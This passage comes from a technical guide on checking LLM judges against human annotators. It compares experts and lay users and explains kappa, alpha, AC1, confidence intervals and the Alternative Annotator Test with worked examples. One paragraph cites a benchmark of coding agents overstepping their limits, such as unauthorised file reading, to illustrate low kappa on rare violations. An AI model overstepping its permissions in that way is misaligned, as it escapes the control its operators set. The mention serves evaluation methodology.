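Both pools ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, despite their differences on individual pairs. Each model's win rate averages thousands of comparisons. Switching pools turns some wins into losses and some losses into wins, but these changes mostly cancel out. Overall, the models' win rates changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

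Two neighbouring models trade places only if the difference between their changes is larger than the gap between them. Jha estimated that this difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, so all but the 0.8-point gap were at least about as large as a typical difference. The closest two models had a 38% chance of swapping but did not. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples.

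More models would make a change much more likely. Ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would be only 2.2 points apart. If the differences follow a normal distribution, each pair of neighbours then has a chance of about 19.5% of swapping. Treating the nine pairs of neighbours as independent, the chance of at least one swap is:

1 − (1 − 0.195)⁹ ≈ 0.86

The 86% in Jha's calculation is rough, because it rests on a standard deviation estimated from just six models and because a single swap between neighbouring models counts as a change. Still, an unchanged ranking of six models is poor evidence that a longer leaderboard would keep its order with different annotators.

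### Judges and specialists

In specialist fields, an LLM judge's agreement with experts can depend on which expert the developer asks. For *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and collected responses from four models. A response was appropriate if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. Four LLM judges and two independent clinicians rated the same 50 responses without knowing which model had written them. One clinician found 52% appropriate and the other 70%.

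| Judge | Rated appropriate | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The clinicians agreed with each other on 37 of the 50 responses. Afrasyab suggests they may have followed different but defensible policies, with one preferring responses that ask for details before giving advice and the other preferring responses that give conditional advice straight away. If so, a developer has to choose a policy before deciding which judge is too lenient.

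The study is small, with 50 responses to only 33 different truncated prompts. Afrasyab, a doctor whose company funded the study, counted 14 prompts that could still be answered despite the truncation and 7 that were administrative or rewriting tasks. Afrasyab also labelled the responses, but the comparisons in the table use only the independent clinicians' labels.

On medical tasks, LLM judges can be stricter than clinicians as well as more lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of LLM judges scored clinical safety almost a point lower than licensed clinicians did. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues collected 9,217 scores from 11 physicians across seven studies. Claude Opus 4.6 was stricter than the physicians on published diagnostic cases, with an average score of 71% against their 88%, but slightly more lenient on emergency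 cases, with 82% against 78%. Judges and doctors can also agree. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians and a panel of three judges gave nearly identical verdicts on whether a model had given in to a patient's pressure in 95 conversations. The annotator's background probably matters less when the question is clear-cut.

A direct comparison of experts and ordinary users comes from Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 prompts on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4 compare two responses to each. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay users per field compared the same responses:

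| | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Experts and other experts | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay users | 80% | 80% |

GPT-4 looks like a good judge when lay users provide the labels but a mediocre one when experts do. With 25 prompts per field, however, the gap is only four or five prompts. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four points in each field, or about one prompt. GPT-4 is also an old model. In *LexRubric* (2026), the newer Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79% of individual criteria. The sample covered 50 tasks with answers from six models, and the study had no lay users for comparison.

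### Judges don't always side with the crowd

On some tasks, LLMs agree with experts more than crowdworkers do. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three LLMs rate 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. They measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while crowdworkers agreed with the experts less. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 165 crowdworkers also agreed with trained human coders less than LLMs did.

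Both studies used written definitions, which may explain the difference from MultiPref. Kumar and colleagues note that crowdworkers tend not to read complex guidelines, whereas an LLM has the full text in its prompt. But the pattern doesn't hold for every task with set questions. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an independent expert relabelled 120 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of the comments and with an LLM's label on 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements between the expert and the LLM, the LLM labelled the comment anti-immigrant and the expert did not.

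Pools of annotators differ most on matters of taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), trained writers preferred a human-written excerpt to an AI-written one in 82.7% of 150 comparisons, while lay readers did so in 44.0%. A judge that always chose the human excerpt would agree with the trained writers almost twice as often as with the lay readers. After the researchers fine-tuned the AI on an author's books, the gap between the pools shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. The effect of changing annotators can therefore depend on which models wrote the responses, even for the same kind of task.

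A larger study, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), found a similar split between 28 readers with degrees in creative writing and 516 general readers. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained group). Labels from a few general readers would therefore be unreliable for any one pair, even though the group as a whole favoured the AI's writing.

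### Experts or users?

The case for experts is strongest where a response can be wrong in ways that users can't detect. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, one dietitian rejected a response for a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and a psychologist objected to one that suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. More lay votes would not catch these errors if most lay people lack the necessary knowledge or like a fluent but false answer.

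If the aim is to satisfy users, their own judgments are more direct evidence than an expert's. Some of the dietitians and psychologists preferred short, simple responses because they expected clients to find them easier to follow. They were predicting what lay readers would understand, which lay readers could have reported themselves. Similarly, a company that sells popular fiction might reject text its customers would enjoy if it relied only on trained writers to judge it.

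Hiring experts doesn't guarantee informative labels either. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,539 scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences from practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. The researchers varied the prompt to produce responses at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two responses directly, they favoured the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored responses against a detailed list of criteria, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, close to chance. The intended order isn't a perfect standard, but the same lawyers' verdicts were much less informative when they scored responses than when they compared them.

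Many products have to be both correct and pleasant to use. A developer of a diet chatbot could ask dietitians to check accuracy and safety, ask users which response they prefer, and report the judge's agreement with each group separately. A single average would hide the difference, because a judge that matches users on 80% of pairs and dietitians on 60% would average 70%, the same as a judge with the opposite results.

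A developer can also train a judge to match the chosen pool. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on physicians' scores. On one set of difficult diagnostic cases, training on only 93 scored responses raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. The researchers suggest retraining such a judge on specialists' or local doctors' scores to see whether a study's conclusions would change. But a judge trained this way can also copy its panel's faults. Buckley and colleagues suspect that their judge gave one response a generous score because it had learned from a lenient physician's grading.

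### What to disclose about the annotators

Reports often leave out details that readers need to judge whether a pool of annotators was suitable. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. For about 90% of the tasks, researchers reported how they had recruited annotators, and for 87% they reported the annotators' expertise. They published guidelines for only 34%, and reported language proficiency for 24% and training for 19%. Studies that used annotators to evaluate models gave less detail than those that used them to build datasets. The percentages are approximate because an LLM extracted this information, and it matched human-checked labels about 80% of the time on a test set.

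A report of a judge's agreement rate should state at least:

- how many annotators there were, how the developer recruited them, and what relevant expertise, language skills and training they had
- what instructions they received, and whether they had seen the judge's verdicts or had a stake in the result
- how many people labelled each pair and how often they agreed
- how the developer turned their votes into a gold label, including what happened when they split
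- the judge's agreement with each pool, if there was more than one

Labellers' demographics can matter too, especially for subjective questions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six LLMs with six male and six female graduate students on 150 items. On a 0 to 10 scale, the LLMs' agreement was 0.81 with the women and 0.75 with the men, where 1 is perfect. On a 0 to 5 scale, the two figures were almost the same. With six people in each group, the gap on the 0 to 10 scale may reflect the individuals more than their gender. The researchers also caution that graduate students don't represent the wider population of annotators.

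Releasing each annotator's labels, with names removed, lets other researchers test a different pool of annotators or a different way of combining votes. The choice can greatly change the measured agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

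## Which statistic should be reported, and how precise is it?

After choosing the annotators and deciding how to score ties and split votes, a developer still has to choose a statistic. Raw agreement is the usual one, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Several other statistics correct for this, but their assumptions about chance differ so much that the same verdicts can score 0.16 on one and 0.91 on another.

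### What counts as chance

Raw agreement is the plain agreement rate used so far. When A and B are equally common, random guessing already gives 50%, as in the ten-pair example. Cohen's kappa measures how far the judge gets from that baseline towards perfect agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With p_e = 0.5, 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and negative when it is lower.

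To find p_e, multiply the two raters' rates for each verdict and add up the results. If both pass 95% of responses and fail 5%, p_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The other statistics treat the same case differently:

| Statistic | Assumption about chance | Chance level if both raters pass 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | No correction |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater gives verdicts at random, at their own usual rates | 90.5% |
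| Krippendorff's alpha | All raters draw verdicts at random from one shared pool | About 90.5% |
| Gwet's AC1 | Raters guess on only some items, and on few of them when one verdict dominates | 9.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | None, but a random guesser always averages 50% with two labels | 50% |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled at random. It works with any number of raters and with missing verdicts, and it can count a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as larger than one between 4 and 5. *Rating Roulette* (2025) and *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefer it for these reasons. For two raters choosing between A, B and a tie, alpha is usually almost equal to kappa.

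Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different chance term:

p_e = (1 / (K − 1)) × the sum of π(1 − π) over all verdicts

K is the number of possible verdicts, and π is the average of the rates at which the two raters give a particular verdict. When there are two equally common verdicts, the chance term is 50% in both AC1 and kappa. As one verdict becomes more common, the chance term rises towards 100% in kappa and falls towards zero in AC1.

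Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on each gold label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It assumes the gold labels are true. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. That is a good argument when the labels come from unit tests or an answer key. But a preference label is only a person's opinion, so a measure of agreement between two raters makes more sense.

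### When one verdict is rare

The choice of statistic matters most when labels are lopsided, which is common in safety tests because most responses are harmless. The table shows four made-up results, each on 1,000 responses. The careful judge correctly labels 92% of the harmful responses and 92% of the harmless ones. The weak judge finds only 10 of the 50 harmful responses and wrongly flags 40 harmless ones. The last judge flags nothing.

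| | Careful judge, 500 harmful | Careful judge, 50 harmful | Weak judge, 50 harmful | Never flags, 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Balanced accuracy | 92% | 92% | 58% | 50% |

The careful judge's kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.50 only because harmful responses are rarer in the second set. Under the common verbal bands, the first value is "almost perfect" and the second is "moderate". Some researchers therefore avoid kappa on lopsided sets. Zhao and colleagues reported raw agreement and AC1 instead of kappa in their human validation. On one of their sets, two annotators agreed on 49 of 50 pairs. If one of them had given the same verdict on all 50, kappa would have been 0. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM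 Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) also uses AC1 as its main measure because most documents in a search test are irrelevant.

But AC1 also has a serious weakness. The careful judge and the weak one both score 0.91, and the judge that never flags anything scores highest. A high AC1 on a lopsided set therefore isn't evidence that a judge can find the rare cases.

A low kappa can also be a real warning. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on violations involving file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to rarity, which is part of the explanation. But if a person flags two runs out of 100 and the judge flags two different ones, they agree on 96% of the runs and kappa is −0.02, even though the judge has missed every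 violation. A kappa near zero doesn't prove that the judge is this bad, but it means that high raw agreement is no evidence that the judge is good.

Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give an example where raw agreement favours the worse of two judges. Their gold set had 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 63 of 83 (76%) | 47 of 83 (57%) |
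| Harmless responses passed | 784 of 917 (85%) | 848 of 917 (92%) |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

They prefer Judge A because they want to compare how often different models break the rules. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A true difference of ten points would appear as about six points with Judge A and five with Judge B. Judge B could still be the better choice for a developer who wants few false alarms.

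Raw agreement can also hide a one-sided error. A judge that is wrong on 10% of answers can put a model's score ten points too high if every error is in the model's favour. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of judges on marking trivia answers as correct or incorrect. It measured agreement with Scott's pi, which is nearly identical to alpha for two raters. One judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. Judges with a pi above 0.80 gave scores within about five points of the human ones.

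### When the better answer is always in position A

If the developer shuffles the order of the responses in each preference pair, A and B are each the right answer about equally often, which avoids most of the problems that unbalanced labels cause for kappa. Without shuffling, one position may be right much more often than the other, and kappa can then be low even when the judge agrees with the human labels on most pairs.

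Suppose the preferred response is always in position A, so every gold label is "A". A judge that picks A on 90% of the pairs agrees with the labels on 90% of them. Chance agreement is also 90%, because the labels are A 100% of the time and 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. It is also 0 for a judge that picks A at any other rate below 100%. For a judge that always picks A, the formula gives 0/0, so kappa is undefined.

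A kappa of zero is useful when every preferred answer is in position A, because such a set can't distinguish a judge that recognises good answers from one that always picks position A, which would get 100% raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe this problem in RewardBench, where the usual loading program puts every chosen response in position A. They had predicted kappas of no more than 0.05. After they put each pair in random order, their judges' kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

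### Twenty-one judges on three gold sets

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026, from 21 judge models by nine providers. These are the ranges for the three gold sets:

| | Comparisons | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

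The judges are much harder to tell apart on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, than on JudgeBench, where one answer is correct. Their order also changes, with Llama 3.3 70B ranking 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked near the top on both sets and on RewardBench.

The researchers also ran 17 of the judges several times on the same pairs. Two gave almost identical verdicts every time but had a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had an alpha of 0.992 across its runs, yet its rate of choosing the answer in position A was 19 points from an even split. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points. This combination is to be expected, though Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. They ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a biased judge repeats its bias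 and only a position swap can reveal it.

### Why 85% became 0.48

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They say that chance agreement is about one third with three balanced labels (A, B and tie), so a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

The formula gives a different answer. With 85% agreement and chance at one third, kappa is (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775. Rearranging the formula shows what chance level would produce 0.48:

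p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.71

For chance agreement to be 71%, both raters would have to favour the same verdict and each give it about 84% of the time, which is far from balanced. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, contrary to what Norman and colleagues write.

The more likely explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The agreement rate leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while kappa includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 65% with ties counted (0.333 + 0.48 × 0.667 = 0.653), close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 on MT-Bench with ties. This calculation is not in Norman and colleagues' paper, and it is approximate because they don't give the share of each verdict.

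Judge 1 from the earlier example, which never calls a tie, shows the same effect. It matches 60 of the 70 gold labels that have a winner, or 85.7%. With chance agreement at one half, its kappa on those pairs is 0.71. Adding the 30 tied pairs reduces agreement to 60%. If the judge picks A and B equally often, chance agreement is 2 × 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.35, and kappa falls to (0.60 − 0.35) / 0.65 = 0.38. Correcting for chance accounts for 14 points of the drop from 85.7% agreement to a kappa of 0.38, and including the ties accounts for the other 33.

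The other two gold sets provide a further check, because they have no ties. The averages in this table come from the 21 judges' published results:

| | Average agreement | Chance level | Gap that chance predicts | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91% | 1/2 | 9 points | 10 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 1/2 | 21 points | 24 points |
| MT-Bench | 83% | 1/3 | 8 points | 39 points |

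Chance explains nearly all of the gap where there are no ties, but only a small part of it on MT-Bench. The low kappas on MT-Bench mostly reflect how often one side called a tie when the other didn't, so they don't mean that most of the judges' apparent agreement was luck.

This also affects how the judges rank. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched people almost equally often when the person had picked a winner (84.5% and 84.3%), yet DeepSeek ranked 3rd by kappa and Claude 13th. The most likely reason is that they treated ties differently. A developer whose judge must always name a winner can ignore that difference.

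In *MindTailor*, three LLM judges agreed with one another on 66–76% of items when ties were counted and 82–91% when they were excluded. If a developer reports only the rate without ties, any kappa reported with it should exclude the same ties.

The rearranged formula is a quick way to check any published pair of agreement and kappa figures. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and attributes the difference to one category dominating the ratings. But these figures imply a chance agreement of 51%. If the ratings had two categories, they were split almost evenly between them, and a kappa of 0.59 is normal for 80% agreement.

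### How precise is an agreement rate?

A gold set is a sample of the pairs that a developer might have used, and another sample would give a somewhat different agreement rate. For a rate p on n independent pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 80% agreement on 200 pairs, this is 80% ± 5.5 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs:

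| Independent pairs | Margin at 80% agreement |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Kappa has a wider interval than the agreement rate. Its margin is roughly the agreement rate's margin divided by 1 − p_e, where p_e is the agreement expected by chance. With 200 pairs and a p_e of 0.5, an agreement rate of 80% ± 5.5 points gives a kappa of 0.60 ± 0.11. Afrasyab found a kappa of 0.47 between two clinicians on 50 responses, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.68, which spans poor to quite good agreement.

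The simple formula fails on very small samples. For the ten-pair example, where the judge matched eight labels, it gives an upper limit of 105%. The Wilson interval, which never goes above 100%, gives about 49% to 94%. That range includes 50%, so ten pairs are too few to rule out a judge that guesses. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate on fewer than 100 items. Many researchers use the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies. Arawjo advises against it below 100 items because its intervals were too narrow in nearly every test.

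These margins assume that the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. Norman and colleagues' study has 2,391 comparisons on MT-Bench's 80 questions, or about 30 per question. If a judge misunderstands one question, it may get many of those comparisons wrong. The standard error, which the formula multiplies by 1.96, should then allow for the grouping. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that grouped standard errors on three benchmarks were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as ordinary ones.

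A common approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between the judge's results on pairs that share a prompt. If a developer makes 200 pairs from 40 prompts, five from each, and ρ is 0.2, the margin grows from 5.5 to 7.4 points, the same as with 111 independent pairs. More pairs from the same prompts would help little, so adding prompts is usually better. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that even the corrected intervals tend to be too narrow when there are only a few groups.

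Norman and colleagues give no intervals for agreement because they used every item in each gold set. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how the judges did on those items, but a developer wants to know how a judge will do on new ones. On MT-Bench, the margin for kappa is about ±0.03 even if all the comparisons are independent. Llama 3.3 70B, in 5th place with 0.465, was only 0.03 ahead of the judge in 15th place. On JudgeBench, its kappa was 0.28, with a margin of about ±0.1, while the judge in 10th place had 0.60. Its poor result on JudgeBench is therefore well established, but its 5th place on MT-Bench isn't.

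An interval of this kind also applies only to one judge model with one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) included the variation between judge models and prompt wordings in two applications, on safety and political ideology. The ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce this error, so a claim about LLM judges in general needs results from several models and prompts.

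### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Suppose Judge X matches 80% of 200 gold labels and Judge Y matches 85%. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples gives a difference of 5 ± 7.4 points, so X might be the better judge. But both judges saw the same pairs, and the pairs on which both were right or both were wrong don't affect the difference. The developer should look at the rest:

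| | Judge Y matches | Judge Y misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge X matches** | 155 | 5 |
| **Judge X misses** | 15 | 25 |

Only 20 pairs separate the judges, and Y wins 15 of them. If b and c are the two counts of pairs that only one judge matched, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is √(20 − 100/200) / 200, or 2.2 points. The difference is then 5 ± 4.3 points, which is fairly good evidence that Y is better. If X had instead been right on 20 pairs that Y missed, and Y on 30 that X missed, the rates would still be 80% and 85%, but the difference would be 5 ± 6.9 points. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two percentages alone.

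Miller recommends publishing the paired difference with its standard error, and gives a version of the standard error for pairs that share prompts. For small samples, Arawjo suggests the slightly adjusted Bonett–Price interval and McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where one judge matches the human label and the other does not.

Detecting a small difference between judges takes a lot of data. If two judges differ on 10% of pairs and one is truly two percentage points better, a developer needs about 1,950 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

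### What to publish

No single statistic is enough, because each hides something that another reveals. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives alpha, kappa and raw agreement together for this reason. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) publishes raw agreement and kappa with intervals, alongside the same statistics for pairs of human experts. For a judge of preference pairs, a developer should publish:

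- the full table of verdicts, with a row for each gold label and a column for each verdict by the judge, plus the number of verdicts that changed after a position swap
- the tie rule, and the number of pairs behind each percentage
- raw agreement and a chance-corrected figure such as kappa, both calculated on the same pairs
- a 95% interval for each, with the method and the number of different prompts
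- the success rate on each gold label, if some labels are rare

The table is the most valuable item, since all the other figures follow from it except a correction for shared prompts. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) has a good example. An LLM judge and a person each gave 521 fields in bibliography entries one of three labels, F, P or S:

| | Person: F | Person: P | Person: S |
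|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: F** | 98 | 44 | 16 |
| **Judge: P** | 1 | 252 | 12 |
| **Judge: S** | 13 | 16 | 69 |

The paper gives an agreement rate of 80.4% and a kappa of 0.67. Readers can use the nine counts to calculate an AC1 of 0.72 and a balanced accuracy of 80%, and to see that in 44 of the 102 disagreements the judge chose F and the person chose P. The researchers traced many of the disagreements to two fields, the entry type and the DOI (a document's permanent identifier). Without those fields, kappa rose to 0.84. A developer could fix such a problem with a clearer instruction, but would not find it from the agreement rate alone.

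If the judge will compare models, each model's responses should have a separate table. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested Mistral Large as a judge of whether answers to biology questions were correct. Its Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge no better than guessing, was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B.

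## How close to human agreement is close enough?

Developers often conclude that a judge can replace human raters because it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This is a useful baseline, but what reaching it means depends on why people disagree. The judge may be as good as a judge can be, only as accurate as one person, or wrong in the same ways people are.

### The claim and a caution from MT-Bench

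Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had reached "the same level of agreement between humans", and such claims are still common. *EUDAIMONIA* treats its judge's kappa of 0.71 with annotators as roughly equal to the annotators' kappa of 0.76 with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* defends its use of LLM judges on the grounds that their kappas fell within the range for pairs of human experts.

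That second comparison favours the judges. The experts' kappas compare one expert with another, while each judge's kappa compares it with a label combined from five experts. Combining labels removes some individual errors, so a judge no better than a single expert would score higher than a typical pair of experts. Even so, the judge of validity had a kappa of 0.82, no higher than the lowest of the expert pairs (0.82 to 0.91).

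Zheng and colleagues described a related problem in their own comparison. Suppose three people vote A, A and B on a pair of answers. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so human–human agreement is one third. A judge that picks A matches two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds. The judge seems twice as good as the people, although it only voted with the majority.

They therefore suggested a different upper limit, which is how often the majority verdict matches an individual voter. For the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, the figures were:

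| | Without ties | Counting ties |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other humans | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and humans | 85% | 66% |
| Majority verdict and humans | 90% | 81% |

GPT-4 is 5 points below the limit without ties and 15 points below it when ties count. The limit is slightly too high because the majority includes the vote it is compared with. If a pair has only two votes and they differ, either verdict matches one of them. With two votes on every pair and 81% agreement, the limit would be 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 90.5%, almost exactly the published figure.

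### If everyone's errors are independent

A simple model shows how the two rates are related. Assume that every pair has a better response, that each person picks it with probability p, and that one person's errors have nothing to do with another's. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

human–human agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A judge that is right with probability a agrees with a person at this rate:

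judge–human agreement = ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

The earlier formula for label errors applies here, with one person's verdict as the gold label. If each person is right with probability p = 0.9, two people agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of pairs, and a perfect judge agrees with a person on 90%. A judge that agrees with a person on 85% of pairs is right on about 94% of them, since (0.85 − 0.1) / 0.8 ≈ 0.94.

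| Judge's accuracy equals that of | True accuracy | Agreement with one person |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 90% | 82% |
| A majority of three people | 97% | 88% |
| A perfect judge | 100% | 90% |

In this model, a judge that reaches the human–human agreement rate is as accurate as one person, which may not be enough. If the developer would otherwise use the majority vote of three people, switching to this judge raises the share of wrong labels from about 3% to 10%. To match the majority, the judge would need 88% agreement. The agreement rates of a perfect judge and one as accurate as a single person differ by only eight points, and a sample of 200 pairs has a margin of error of about five points.

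A developer can also estimate p from the human–human rate:

p = (1 + √(2 × human–human agreement − 1)) / 2

For MT-Bench without ties, 81% agreement between people implies that each person was right 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with people implies that it was right 94% of the time. The same calculation for *EUDAIMONIA*, with agreement rates of 88.9% between people and 86.7% for the judge, gives 94% for a person and 92% for the judge. These estimates are reliable only if errors are independent.

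### Why people disagree changes the answer

The next table has three made-up gold sets. In the first, each person is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent. In the toss-up set, people always agree on 64% of pairs. On the other 36%, as with the two charity slogans, each person is equally likely to pick either response. In the misleading set, 90% of people pick the better response on four fifths of the pairs, but 90% pick a polished wrong answer on the remaining fifth.

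| | Independent errors | Toss-ups | Misleading answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–human agreement | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement of a perfect judge with a person | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| Highest agreement any judge can expect | 90% | 82% | 90% |

Human–human agreement is the same in all three sets, but a judge can score well above it in the first and can at best match it in the second. In the third, a perfect judge would score eight points below it, and the highest-scoring judge would be one that always picks the popular answer, even though it would be wrong on 20% of pairs.

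Shared errors also make it invalid to infer 94% accuracy from 85% agreement. Suppose a judge picks the popular answer in the misleading set 94% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. It still agrees with a person on 85% of pairs, but its true accuracy is only about 76%.

More votes on each pair would help identify the toss-up set. With five voters, about 22% of its pairs would split 3–2, compared with 8% in each of the other two sets. But the developer can't distinguish independent errors from misleading answers by collecting more votes from the same kind of annotator, because the votes follow the same pattern in both cases. Telling them apart requires an answer key, or people who know something the annotators didn't.

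### The Alternative Annotator Test

Sampling error also makes agreement rates hard to compare. The human–human rate in *EUDAIMONIA* comes from 90 responses, so its margin of error is about 6.5 points. The judge's rate was 2.2 points lower, which is within that margin, so the judge could be as reliable as a person or noticeably worse.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test that puts the burden of proof on the judge. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For verdicts such as A, B or a tie, it works like this:

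1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators the judge matches, and what share the left-out annotator matches.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the judge's. Items with equal shares count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from the annotator's figure, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
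4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the reduced one.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
6. Count the annotators that the judge beat. It passes if it beat at least half.

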